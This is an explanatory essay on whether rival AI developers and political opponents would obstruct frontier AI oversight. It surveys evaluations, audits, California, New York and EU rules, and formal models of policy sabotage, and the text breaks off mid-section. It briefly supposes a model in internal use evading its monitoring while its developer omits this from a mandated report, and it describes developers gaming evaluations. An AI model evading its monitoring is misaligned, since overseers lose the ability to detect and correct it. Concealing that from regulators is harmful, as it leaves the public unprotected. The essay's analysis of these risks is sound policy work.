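# Would Rivals and Political Opponents Obstruct the Oversight of Frontier AI?

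## What oversight of frontier AI consists of, and how it can be obstructed

Frontier AI oversight consists of the arrangements by which governments, outside specialists and AI companies test, check and report on the most capable AI models. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An oversight regime is any standing arrangement for this oversight, whether it rests on a statute or a voluntary agreement. Most regimes date from 2023 or later.

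Oversight of frontier AI depends on developers to supply models and information, and on politicians to write the rules and approve funding. Some of them may not want it to work, because developers compete with one another and politicians compete for office. Researchers have hardly studied whether rivals or political opponents would go so far as to make AI oversight fail. The relevant theory comes from general political science and economics, and applies to AI only by analogy.

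### Evaluations, audits and reporting duties

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In a typical evaluation of dangerous capabilities, the developer lets testers use a model before release. The testers give it tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and compare the results with a threshold the developer set beforehand. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer's own policy commits the company to stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, counts twelve developers that had published such policies, nine of them with capability thresholds.

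Developers run most of these tests themselves and bring in outsiders for some. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the defence think tank RUSI, lists several of these outsiders. METR measures how well models carry out long general-purpose tasks, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

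An audit is an outsider's check on a developer's claims and controls. It covers the company as well as the model, so an auditor may read governance records, interview staff and ask whether the firm followed its own safety policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. It places the best current practice at the lowest level, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which the paper describes as not yet feasible.

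A reporting duty obliges a developer to disclose its plans or its incidents, to the public or to an agency.

Oversight can fail because evaluators lack basic things such as access and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where a tester can only put queries to the model and read its answers, from grey-box access to some of its internal workings and white-box access to all of them. The level of access affects results. When a model fails at a dangerous task, for example, reading its step-by-step reasoning helps a tester tell whether it could not do the task or declined to. Testers also need enough time, and Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Some developers have since taken in embedded assessors,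 who are outside evaluators with working access inside the company.

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit outside testers' access. As Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, a tester could leak a trade secret, and one who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A developer with something to hide could give the same reason, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is the real one.

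Testers also need honest information. Brundage and colleagues point out that published material rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They also worry that auditors who depend on fees from the companies they audit have a motive to please them. Public agencies have trouble getting enough money to hire people. In September 2026, a little over three months before the law it administers takes effect, New York's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

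Overseers can do less with their staff and computers if they lack legal authority. New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that 80 researchers there will test AI systems independently. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models.

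The last requirement is freedom to publish. Developers that give outside evaluators access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are seldom public, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work. An evaluation that only the developer may read can still help the developer, but it gives regulators and customers no information.

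### What the laws require in late 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier models, and binding rules come from the states. The administration has preferred voluntary measures, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for capability. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary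 of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

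SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside auditors. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but that approach could in principle be minimal. In the Carnegie Endowment study *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general design, in which companies devise their own practices but must disclose the evidence, and public bodies have the means to check it. They argue that this design makes sense because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, but add that California still needs to strengthen the checking.

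New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows the thresholds and most of the structure of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it goes further than California's law by requiring large developers to register with the state and by setting a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The reporting period begins once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so a company cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. Illinois goes further still, requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

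The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can serve many different tasks, and presumes that those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of the American one (DLA Piper, 2025). Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how to meet these duties, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, though the Code leaves "appropriate" largely undefined. Signatories submit their safety documents to the Commission's AI Office, whereas California requires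 companies to publish their frameworks on their websites.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | The same | 10²⁵ operations for presumed systemic risk |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
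| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025 and fines from August 2026, on the Act's original timetable |

The American penalties are small relative to the revenues of the companies they apply to. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, the minimum for the "large" class. If these laws restrain anyone, much of the effect probably comes from concern for reputation, which depends on what outsiders can see. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, beginning in 2027. This protects trade secrets, but the public may never learn which company had an accident.

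### From open opposition to sabotage

Resistance to these rules ranges from opposition to deliberate sabotage. Opposition means arguing openly against a rule. While SB 53 was before the legislature, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called it burdensome and said that its vague disclosure duties would not make models safer (Kiowa County Press, *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*). Such opposition is legitimate, and critics of a bill are sometimes right, but it can still change the outcome. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53 before it passed.

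Obstructing a rule means blocking it, delaying it or denying it resources. In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", and the bill failed in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the administration with helping to stop it. The order of events is consistent with that account, though other factors may have contributed.

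Preemption, where a national law displaces state laws on the same matter, is harder to classify. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That would transfer authority if a working federal regime replaced the state duties, but it would obstruct oversight nationwide if nothing adequate did.

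Sabotage means causing a rule already in force to fail. No documented case has surfaced under SB 53, but a hypothetical one shows how it could happen. A developer's staff discover that a model in internal use has been evading its monitoring, and the company omits the discovery from the summary it sends the Office of Emergency Services, so the Office has nothing to act on. When the model later does serious harm, the reporting system appears to the public to have missed the problem. SB 53 addresses this kind of conduct by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

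The company in this example wants to avoid trouble, and the reporting system fails as a by-product. The saboteur in political scientists' formal models wants the system to fail, because someone else will get the blame. An outside observer might see the same false report in either case.

A developer games an evaluation when it makes the result look better than the truth, for instance by reporting only its best runs or by tuning a model to the questions it expects. The measurement is then wrong, even though the tester is honest and the standard hasn't changed. Regulatory capture affects the people who judge and the standards they apply, until regulation serves the regulated firms, or some of them, instead of the public. A captured regulator can run an accurate test but set the pass mark too low. Shopping around for a lenient auditor falls somewhere between gaming and capture.

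Deeper access and unannounced tests help against gaming but do little about capture. For capture, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. Such moves are common in a small field. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the incident reports. Cooling-off rules are meant to manage moves like these, though the moves are not evidence of capture.

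Gaming and capture also differ from sabotage in what the public sees. Sabotage makes oversight visibly fail, while a gamed or captured regime appears to succeed, and whoever runs it may get the credit.

### Who might obstruct, and who judges

Rival developers are the obvious candidates to obstruct oversight. Each company regulated by SB 53 also competes with the others, so it might want an audit to embarrass a rival but want the same audit scheme to leave its own models alone. An opposition party may gain if a governor's AI law fails in public. A government in power can also obstruct oversight by withholding staff and money or by pressuring another level of government. Party affiliation is a poor guide to who will obstruct, since a Republican White House worked against a Republican's bill in Utah. Investors in the developers can pay for lobbying or for campaigns against candidates who favour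 oversight.

What a rival or political opponent could gain from obstructing oversight depends on the audience. Voters judge officeholders every few years, mostly from a distance. Regulators deal with the same few companies repeatedly and can demand documents. Customers judge a product and can leave if they have an alternative. All three must infer something they cannot observe, such as a regulator's competence or a developer's honesty, from outcomes they can observe.

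### How one success or failure changes a belief

Revising a belief after new evidence is called updating, and Bayes' rule gives the benchmark for how far the belief should move. Suppose a regulator is either capable or weak, and an observer thinks the two equally likely, so that the starting belief in "capable", the prior, is 0.5. A capable regulator succeeds 80% of the time, say by catching a dangerous flaw before release. A weak one succeeds 40% of the time. After one success, the observer should ask what share of all successes come from capable regulators:

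(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

After one failure, the corresponding share is:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

A success raises the belief by 0.17 and a failure lowers it by 0.25. Failure moves it further because it is rarer. A regulator chosen at random succeeds 60% of the time in this example. The two resulting beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the starting belief of 0.5 (0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5), so an observer who updates correctly cannot expect in advance that the result will leave them more or less impressed.

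Someone who secretly turned a success into a failure would therefore leave the observer's belief at 0.25 instead of 0.67. Gaming would instead make both successes and failures less informative. If developers learned to pass a weak regulator's tests, so that its regime appeared to succeed 70% of the time, one success would raise the belief only to 0.53, and one failure would lower it only to 0.40. A capable regulator would then find it harder to prove itself.

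These figures apply to an observer who knows both success rates, can recognise a success, and does not suspect that anyone has tampered with the result. The second condition is hard to meet for AI, because a year without a disaster may mean either that oversight worked or that nothing dangerous came along.

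## When an opposition party gains by making a policy fail

An observer who does not know that someone has sabotaged a policy will think less of the person who ran it. But opposition parties often work against policies openly, and voters can take that into account when they judge the result. In *A theory of policy sabotage*, Hirsch and Kastellec (2022) use a formal model of elections and public policy in general to explain why a party would sabotage a policy even when voters can see it doing so.

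### The players and what they want

Only a voter and a saboteur make choices in the model. The incumbent and the challenger each produce policies that match their own ideology. Either politician may be capable or weak. A capable politician's policies succeed more often, but the voter cannot observe ability directly. The saboteur, who can represent an opposition party or a hostile official, prefers the challenger's ideology.

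The game has two periods with an election between them. In the first period the saboteur can sabotage the incumbent's policy, which takes no effort and makes failure certain. The voter sees whether the saboteur interfered and whether the policy succeeded, and then keeps the incumbent or elects the challenger. In the second period the winner produces another policy. The saboteur lets it run, because no election follows and the saboteur also benefits when policies succeed.

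That last assumption is the unusual one. Hirsch and Kastellec illustrate it with the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. They argue that Republicans who opposed the law would still have wanted it to cover more people at lower cost if it could never be repealed. The assumption matters because sabotage would need no explanation if the opposition simply wanted its opponents' policies to fail. In the model, the opposition gives up a policy success now for a better chance of a government it prefers later.

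The voter keeps the incumbent if the belief that the incumbent is capable reaches a threshold:

threshold = c − d / (v × (h − l))

Here c is the probability the voter gives to the challenger being capable, d is how much the voter prefers the incumbent's ideology, v is the value the voter places on a successful policy, and h and l are the success rates of capable and weak politicians. Suppose h is 0.8, l is 0.4 and c is 0.5. A voter with no ideological preference then has a threshold of 0.5. If the voter slightly prefers the challenger's ideology, by 4% of v, the threshold rises to 0.6.

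### When the opposition knows no more than voters

Suppose a governor sets up an office to test AI models, and an opposition party can openly refuse to fund its staff because it controls one chamber of the legislature. The office succeeds when it catches a dangerous flaw. With the same starting belief and success rates as in the earlier regulator example, a success raises voters' belief that the governor is capable to 0.67, and a failure lowers it to 0.25. If the opposition sabotages the office, the belief stays at 0.5, because voters know that the office had no chance to succeed and that the opposition had no inside knowledge to reveal.

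Hirsch and Kastellec sort incumbents into four groups by what the voter would do after a success, after a failure and with no news. These figures give the following groups.

| Incumbent | Voter's threshold | Result if the policy runs | Result after sabotage | What an uninformed saboteur does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unpopular | 0.67 or more | Loses, whatever happens | Loses | Lets the policy run |
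| Somewhat unpopular | 0.5 to 0.67 | Wins only after a success (60%) | Loses | Sabotages |
| Somewhat popular | 0.25 to 0.5 | Wins only after a success (60%) | Wins | Lets the policy run |
| Very popular | 0.25 or less | Wins, whatever happens | Wins | Lets the policy run |

With a threshold of 0.6, the governor is behind but could recover. If the office runs normally, it succeeds 60% of the time, and each success gets the governor re-elected. Sabotage cuts that chance to zero. The governor's reputation stays where it was, but voters never see the success that would have changed their minds.

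At a threshold of 0.4, the governor is ahead and can lose the election only if the policy fails. Sabotage would guarantee the governor's re-election, so the opposition does better to wait for a genuine failure, which happens 40% of the time. If the governor is very popular or very unpopular, sabotage would destroy a possible success without changing the election result.

Even when sabotage works, the opposition gives up a 60% chance of a policy it would benefit from. If the party cares about the future as much as the present, sabotage is worthwhile in this example when it values the ideological gain from a change of government more than about 1.07 times as much as a successful policy.

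The boundary between somewhat unpopular and somewhat popular is sharp in the model, but real parties have only polls to judge it by. If an opposition thought thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 were equally likely, sabotage would lower the governor's chance of re-election only from 60% to 50%, and the opposition would still give up the policy's 60% chance of success. Uncertainty about where voters stand may therefore discourage open sabotage in close contests.

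### When the opposition knows more than voters

Legislators and officials who deal with a governor every week may know much more than voters about the governor's ability. In Hirsch and Kastellec's second version of the model, the saboteur knows the incumbent's ability exactly. Sabotage then becomes a signal from which voters can infer something about that ability.

An opposition party has conflicting motives when choosing which incumbents to sabotage. A capable incumbent's policy is more likely to succeed, so sabotaging it wastes more, but a capable incumbent is also more likely to win re-election if left alone. What voters infer from sabotage depends on which motive is stronger, which depends on how much weight they give to policy results.

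When the incumbent is somewhat unpopular, the model has several equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies and beliefs in which neither player gains by changing course alone. In one, the saboteur never sabotages because doing so would get the incumbent re-elected. The voter judges the incumbent by results and would see any sabotage as an attempt to hide that the incumbent is capable.

In another equilibrium, the saboteur always sabotages, so the voter learns nothing and replaces an incumbent who was already behind. If the saboteur unexpectedly held back, the voter would conclude that the incumbent was too capable for sabotage to be worth the loss, and would keep the incumbent even after a failure.

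Both patterns depend on what the voter would infer from a move that never happens. Hirsch and Kastellec restrict these inferences with a standard rule called D1. Under it, a voter who sees a surprising move concludes that the incumbent is the type against whom that move would benefit the saboteur under the widest range of voter reactions.

A third equilibrium needs no such rule, because sabotage happens in some cases and not in others. With the same figures and a threshold of 0.6, the saboteur sabotages a capable governor half the time and a weak one a third of the time. A voter who knows this infers from sabotage that the governor is probably capable:

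(0.5 × 1/2) / (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.25 / 0.417 = 0.6

If the saboteur holds back, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.43. A success then raises it to 0.6, and a failure lowers it to 0.2.

Sabotage thus improves the governor's reputation, yet the saboteur still chooses it. At a belief of exactly 0.6, the voter has no preference between the candidates, and in equilibrium re-elects the governor more often after a success than after sabotage. How much more often depends on the saboteur's priorities. Suppose the opposition values a change of government at two successful policies and gives the future full weight, and the challenger is as likely to be capable as not. The voter then re-elects the governor about 66% of the time after a success, 8% after sabotage and never after an ordinary failure. Without sabotage, a capable governor wins 53% of the time and a weak one 26%, so sabotage lowers the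 chances of both.

Hirsch and Kastellec say the opposition sabotages a policy because it fears that a success would improve the incumbent's reputation even more than sabotage does. In this equilibrium, however, success and sabotage both leave the voter's belief about the incumbent at 0.6, and only the chance of re-election differs. Real voters don't choose at random with an 8% probability, so the percentages are better read as the odds of an uncertain election.

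Sabotage is most frequent when the incumbent trails only slightly. At a threshold of 0.52, sabotage occurs 92% of the time against a capable governor and 85% of the time against a weak one. At 0.64, the rates fall to 22% and 13%.

The voter does best if sabotage never occurs and the saboteur does best if it always does, so their interests don't determine which equilibrium will occur. Hirsch and Kastellec find the mixed pattern the most plausible because it is the only one in which both moves occur. The choice of equilibrium matters for testing the theory, because finding no sabotage of somewhat unpopular incumbents would not show that the model was wrong.

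A saboteur that does not know whether a very popular incumbent is capable would leave that incumbent alone, but one that knows would sabotage often. The incumbent would win even after a failure, so sabotaging a capable one brings no extra electoral benefit, and it wastes a policy that was more likely to succeed. Because sabotage does the saboteur more harm when the incumbent is capable, it is credible evidence that the incumbent is weak.

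At a threshold of 0.2, the opposition always sabotages a weak governor and sabotages a capable one a quarter of the time. When voters see sabotage, their belief that the governor is capable falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If they see no sabotage, they know the governor is capable. With the priorities assumed above, the governor's chance of re-election falls from 100% to about 56%.

### Sabotage as an election approaches

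Hirsch and Kastellec's saboteur makes one decision before the election. *Dynamic Policy Sabotage* (Gieczewski and Li 2020) models a whole term of office, in which the incumbent chooses when to enact a policy and the opposition chooses at each moment how hard to sabotage it. The published version (2022) has the same main results. Sabotage is public but takes effort, and each increase takes more effort than the last. It slows success but does not rule it out. Both parties care only about winning.

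Voters do not know whether the policy is sound. A sound policy produces visible successes at random moments, at an average rate r, and an unsound one never does. One success therefore proves the policy sound, and voters lose confidence while they wait. If they start with a belief p that the policy is sound, their belief after time t without a success is:

belief = p × e^(−rt) / (p × e^(−rt) + 1 − p)

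With a starting belief of 0.6, a success rate of 2 and a term of length 1, voters' belief falls to 0.36 halfway through the term and to 0.17 by election day if there is no success. Voters re-elect the incumbent if their belief on election day is at least the policy's running cost divided by its success rate, with each success worth 1. A running cost of 1.5 would make this threshold 0.75.

With these figures, an incumbent with a very popular policy delays it. If voters start with a belief of 0.9, the incumbent waits until at least 45% of the term has passed, so that their confidence does not have time to fall below 0.75 by election day. The opposition leaves such a policy alone, since preventing a success would not change the election result. An incumbent with a moderately popular policy needs a visible success before the election, so it enacts the policy immediately, if at all, and the opposition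 sabotages it.

The threat of sabotage can be enough to stop a policy. In the simplified example, a policy with a starting belief of 0.6 has a 52% chance of a visible success before the election if nobody interferes (0.6 × (1 − e⁻²)). Gieczewski and Li assume that an incumbent who does nothing has a 50% chance of re-election, so the policy is worth enacting. If the opposition would hold the success rate at 1.5, the chance of success falls to 47% (0.6 × (1 − e⁻¹·⁵)). The incumbent is then better off dropping the policy, and the public sees no sabotage because none takes place.

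Sabotage also leads voters to blame the incumbent somewhat less for failure. After a full term without success, voters who know that the opposition held the rate at 1.5 have a belief of 0.25 instead of 0.17. That is still far below 0.75, so the incumbent loses.

The example keeps the level of sabotage constant, but in the model the opposition increases it as the election approaches. Preventing a success early in the term may achieve little, because the policy might succeed a few months later anyway. Preventing one just before the election turns certain defeat into certain victory. The opposition would prefer to save all its sabotage for the end, but very intense sabotage takes too much effort, so the party starts at once and builds up.

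This pattern depends on everyone knowing the election date. Where a government can call an election or fall at any time, as in many parliamentary systems, Gieczewski and Li find that sabotage usually declines over time. As the policy goes without success, the opposition comes to doubt that it will ever work and sees less need to interfere.

Gieczewski and Li also consider a version of their model in which the opposition can try to block the policy in the legislature before it becomes law. The opposition makes only a moderate effort to block a moderately popular policy, then sabotages it seriously if it passes. It fights hardest in the legislature against a very popular policy proposed late in the term, provided that blocking is not too difficult, but does not sabotage that policy if it passes. An observer who looked only at votes and speeches could therefore badly misjudge which policies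 were in danger of sabotage.

### Blocking a policy to send a signal

Blocking a policy before it takes effect also hides what it would have done. *A Political Economy of the Separation of Electoral Origin* (Buisseret 2013), a working paper that led to the article *Together or Apart?* (2016), studies a politician who vetoes good proposals to look discerning. One politician proposes policies and another, the veto player, passes or rejects them. Each may be capable or weak, and only a capable veto player can tell good proposals from bad. Voters see how a policy turns out only if the veto player passes it.

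Suppose each politician is equally likely to be capable or weak. Capable proposers always offer good policies and weak ones do so half the time, so 75% of proposals are good. A capable veto player rejects only the bad 25%. A weak one who thought only of the public would pass everything, but then voters would treat every veto as proof of ability, and a weak politician would be tempted to veto. When voters elect the two politicians separately, Buisseret finds that the weak veto player also rejects 25% of proposals, so voters cannot tell the two types apart by their vetoes. The weak player's vetoes are more or less random, so three quarters of the proposals they block are good.

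In this example, the temptation to veto disappears if voters must keep or replace both politicians together, because a veto makes the proposer look bad and the veto player would lose office too. Voters in the United States elect governors, presidents and legislatures separately, so Buisseret's argument suggests that an AI oversight bill there runs a greater risk of a veto meant to impress voters. An opponent takes little risk, because a rejected bill never produces results that could prove them wrong.

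Legislators sometimes obstruct a bill that they know will pass. *Signaling through Obstruction* (Patty 2016) argues that this can inform voters about a legislator precisely because it is wasteful. It also shows that making legislators' individual actions more transparent can leave the public worse off. The audience may be narrower than the whole electorate. In *The Reputation Politics of the Filibuster* (2023), each party's core primary voters learn which issues their party values from its willingness to bear the burden of a filibuster, the Senate practice of holding up a bill. *The Filibuster as a War of Attrition* supports part of this account. It concludes from evidence on how long filibusters last that they have conveyed real information about how hard senators would fight for an issue.

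These signals concern priorities and commitment, while Hirsch and Kastellec's concern the incumbent's ability. A legislator who delays an AI reporting bill may be showing donors or party activists where he stands, without considering what voters will conclude about the governor. Stone (2013) argues in *Media and gridlock* that obstruction is a more effective signal for the minority party when the media inform voters less well. AI evaluation is technical and few voters follow it closely, so by this argument it is a promising target for obstruction.

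### The Affordable Care Act as the standard example

Theorists of sabotage often cite the Affordable Care Act because opponents worked against it openly for years after it passed. According to Gieczewski and Li, Republican officials in several states imposed burdensome licensing rules on "navigators", the counsellors who help people apply for insurance. Republicans also restricted federal funding for the risk corridors programme, a safety net for participating insurers, and many insurers left the market. Hirsch and Kastellec recount that in 2017 the Trump administration cut off billions of dollars in subsidies that lowered costs for poorer patients.

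Opponents used licensing rules and budget limits and left the central text of the law in place. An opposition that disliked an AI testing office could similarly impose new requirements on its evaluators or leave its posts unfunded.

The case is less useful as a test of the models, because the election results don't show how much damage sabotage did. Gieczewski and Li write that public discontent with the law helped Republicans regain the House and Senate, but they also blame some of that discontent on the Obama administration's own mistakes, including the failed launch of the enrolment website. If sabotage did a great deal of damage, that would fit poorly with the idea that rational voters discount failures they know the opposition caused.

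Both models explain why an opposition party would sabotage an incumbent, so neither fits the 2017 subsidy cuts, which came when Republicans held the presidency. A government that undermines a predecessor's law must have some other motive, perhaps to make the case for repeal. The models also don't explain why a new governor would inherit an AI law and leave it understaffed.

Right after Congress passed the law, Republicans pledged to repeal it, before voters could have learned how it worked. UC3Nomics' *How electoral competition can hinder the search for good reforms* uses this pledge to illustrate a model by Álvaro Delgado Vega, Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper. In their model, voters cannot tell whether a reform serves everyone or only the governing party. An opposition that wants office badly enough promises to repeal both kinds, because voters reward its critical stance. The incumbent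 may respond by enacting bad reforms along with good ones, since voters can no longer learn anything from the promises, or by enacting none. A party can promise repeal without any control over how a policy works, so it could use this tactic against AI oversight from the day a bill is signed.

### Oversight whose success is that nothing happens

The governor's testing office in the example had visible successes, but much of the benefit of AI oversight would consist of accidents that never happen. Suppose voters would see a year without accidents 95% of the time under a capable governor and 90% under a weak one. Such a year would raise their belief that the governor is capable only from 0.50 to 0.51, so the opposition would have almost no good news to suppress. By Hirsch and Kastellec's logic, open sabotage by an uninformed opposition helps it only if the voter's threshold lies between 0.50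 and 0.51.

An accident would still lower the belief to 0.33. But the opposition cannot reliably cause one by refusing to fund an office, whereas the model assumes that sabotage makes failure certain. An underfunded office may still go a year without an accident, and voters might then conclude that it had not needed the money.

Gieczewski and Li suggest a version of their model for such cases, giving nuclear plants and self-driving cars as examples. In this version, an unsound policy fails occasionally, so confidence grows while nothing goes wrong. Take again a starting belief of 0.6 that the regime is sound and a threshold of 0.75, and suppose that an unsound regime produces one visible failure per term on average and a sound one none. A term without failures raises the belief to 0.80. To reach 0.75 by election day, the incumbent would need to start the regime within roughly the first 30%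 of the term. If an unsound regime failed only once in ten terms on average, a term without failures would raise the belief only to 0.62, which is too low to keep the incumbent in office.

Evidence from natural disasters and epidemics is mixed on whether voters reward prevention. Earlier research on US elections found that voters rewarded spending on relief but not on prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed Americans for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) and found majority support for prevention, even when it meant higher taxes. In the survey, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's summary of the study, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). The study also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

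Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may fail to reward prevention because they rarely hear about it. If so, an opposition can deny a governor credit for AI oversight just by not mentioning it. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, are less hopeful that better information would help. In their model, fully rational voters re-elect incumbents at very high rates even when they are certain that those incumbents spend too little on prevention. Both studies concern familiar dangers such as floods and epidemics. Voters have much less experience of AI accidents, and may support preventing them less firmly.

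The calculation also changes when sabotage is secret. An office that receives a misleading report or loses its best staff to a quiet hiring freeze may fail without anyone noticing why. Hirsch and Kastellec set hidden sabotage aside because they expect its results to be more obvious or less interesting, but it may be the more likely kind in AI oversight. Open sabotage would have saved the governor with a threshold of 0.4. But if nobody suspects sabotage, a secretly caused failure lowers the belief to 0.25 and that governor loses. If voters know that the opposition secretly sabotages half of all such policies, whatever the governor's ability, a failure lowers the belief only to 0.43 and the governor survives.

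Heo and Wirsching (2025), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, analyse hidden sabotage by officials who dislike a reform. They find that officials are most tempted to sabotage when voters are torn between the reform and the status quo. Voters who favour the reform become more forgiving of poor results because they suspect interference, while sceptical voters become stricter because good results are also harder to interpret. An incumbent may then drop a useful but unpopular reform, or adopt a useless but popular one and blame the officials when it fails. One of the paper's examples is San Francisco, where police noticeably stepped up stops and arrests as soon as voters had recalled a district attorney whom the police opposed.

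Most voters do not choose a governor based on a single policy, though Gieczewski and Li treat the election as a referendum on one. If AI oversight is a minor issue, even a great success may not save a governor who is behind, so the opposition gains little by preventing it. High stakes could also deter sabotage. In Hirsch and Kastellec's model, with a success rate of 0.8 and no discounting, an informed saboteur sabotages the policy only if it values a change of government more than 1.8 times as much as a successful policy. An opposition that thought the danger from AI was remote might easily meet that condition, but it might not if it believed an AI accident could kill many people.

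### Predictions for the evidence to test

If the electoral models carry over to AI oversight, sabotage should be most common where an incumbent is slightly behind and a visible success could win them the election. Sabotage of safe incumbents would be evidence against the version of the models in which the opposition is uninformed. It would fit the version with an informed opposition if the opposition had good private information about the incumbent's weakness and the incumbent's standing fell afterwards.

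If the motive is electoral, the timing of sabotage should also follow the electoral calendar. Where the election date is fixed, as it is for US governors, sabotage of a moderately popular oversight regime should begin soon after enactment and grow until the vote. Steady budget cuts unrelated to elections would point to ideology or ordinary cost-cutting. So would cuts by a party that is itself in office and has no incumbent rival to discredit.

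Opponents would probably fight very popular measures hardest before they become law and leave them alone afterwards. Moderately popular measures would probably pass more easily but face more sabotage afterwards. A researcher testing this would need to track budgets, appointments and rule-making for some time after the vote, since counting hostile amendments would miss most of the sabotage.

Voters should blame an incumbent less for a failure that they know the opposition caused. Survey experiments can test this by describing the same failure with and without a report of sabotage, and researchers have asked sitting elected officials to make choices about partisan obstruction. Voters in these models switch sides completely at a threshold, but regulators and customers may withdraw their support more gradually, which would change what a saboteur could gain.

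The prediction of deterrence is the hardest to check, because a successful threat leaves no sabotage to observe. The best evidence would be a moderately popular oversight proposal that its sponsors dropped, with records showing that they expected opponents to sabotage it. A proposal that lost a vote would show only that opponents had enough votes to block it.

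## When a rival developer gains by making oversight fail

An opposition party that sabotages an oversight regime gives up a policy success, but a developer has more to consider. The regime inspects the developer's own AI models as well as its competitors', and customers may lose trust in the whole industry if oversight fails. Economists and computer scientists published several models of competition between AI developers in 2025 and 2026. None of the ones discussed below includes a company that can disable an auditor, so any conclusions about obstruction drawn from them are inferences.

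### What a developer gains and loses

Complying with audits takes staff time and computing power and sometimes delays a release. A developer avoids all of this if the regime collapses. It may also keep customers who would have left after a rival passed an audit. In the earlier regulator example, a pass raises customers' belief that a rival's models are safe from 0.5 to 0.67. Without the audit, the belief stays at 0.5, and customers who would have switched at 0.6 stay with the developer.

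However, a failure of oversight may reduce demand for every company's models. Customers often cannot tell one developer's safety practices from another's, so they trust or distrust the industry as a whole, which economists call a collective reputation. The rival may also be found to have caused the failure, and would then face fines, lost contracts and closer scrutiny.

One inequality can hold all of these considerations. A developer obstructs oversight if

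d + c > r × m + p × L

Here d is the business the developer would lose to a rival that the audit shows to be safer, c is the developer's compliance cost, and m is the developer's sales. The variable r is the share of total demand that disappears if oversight fails, p is the chance of exposure, and L is the penalty.

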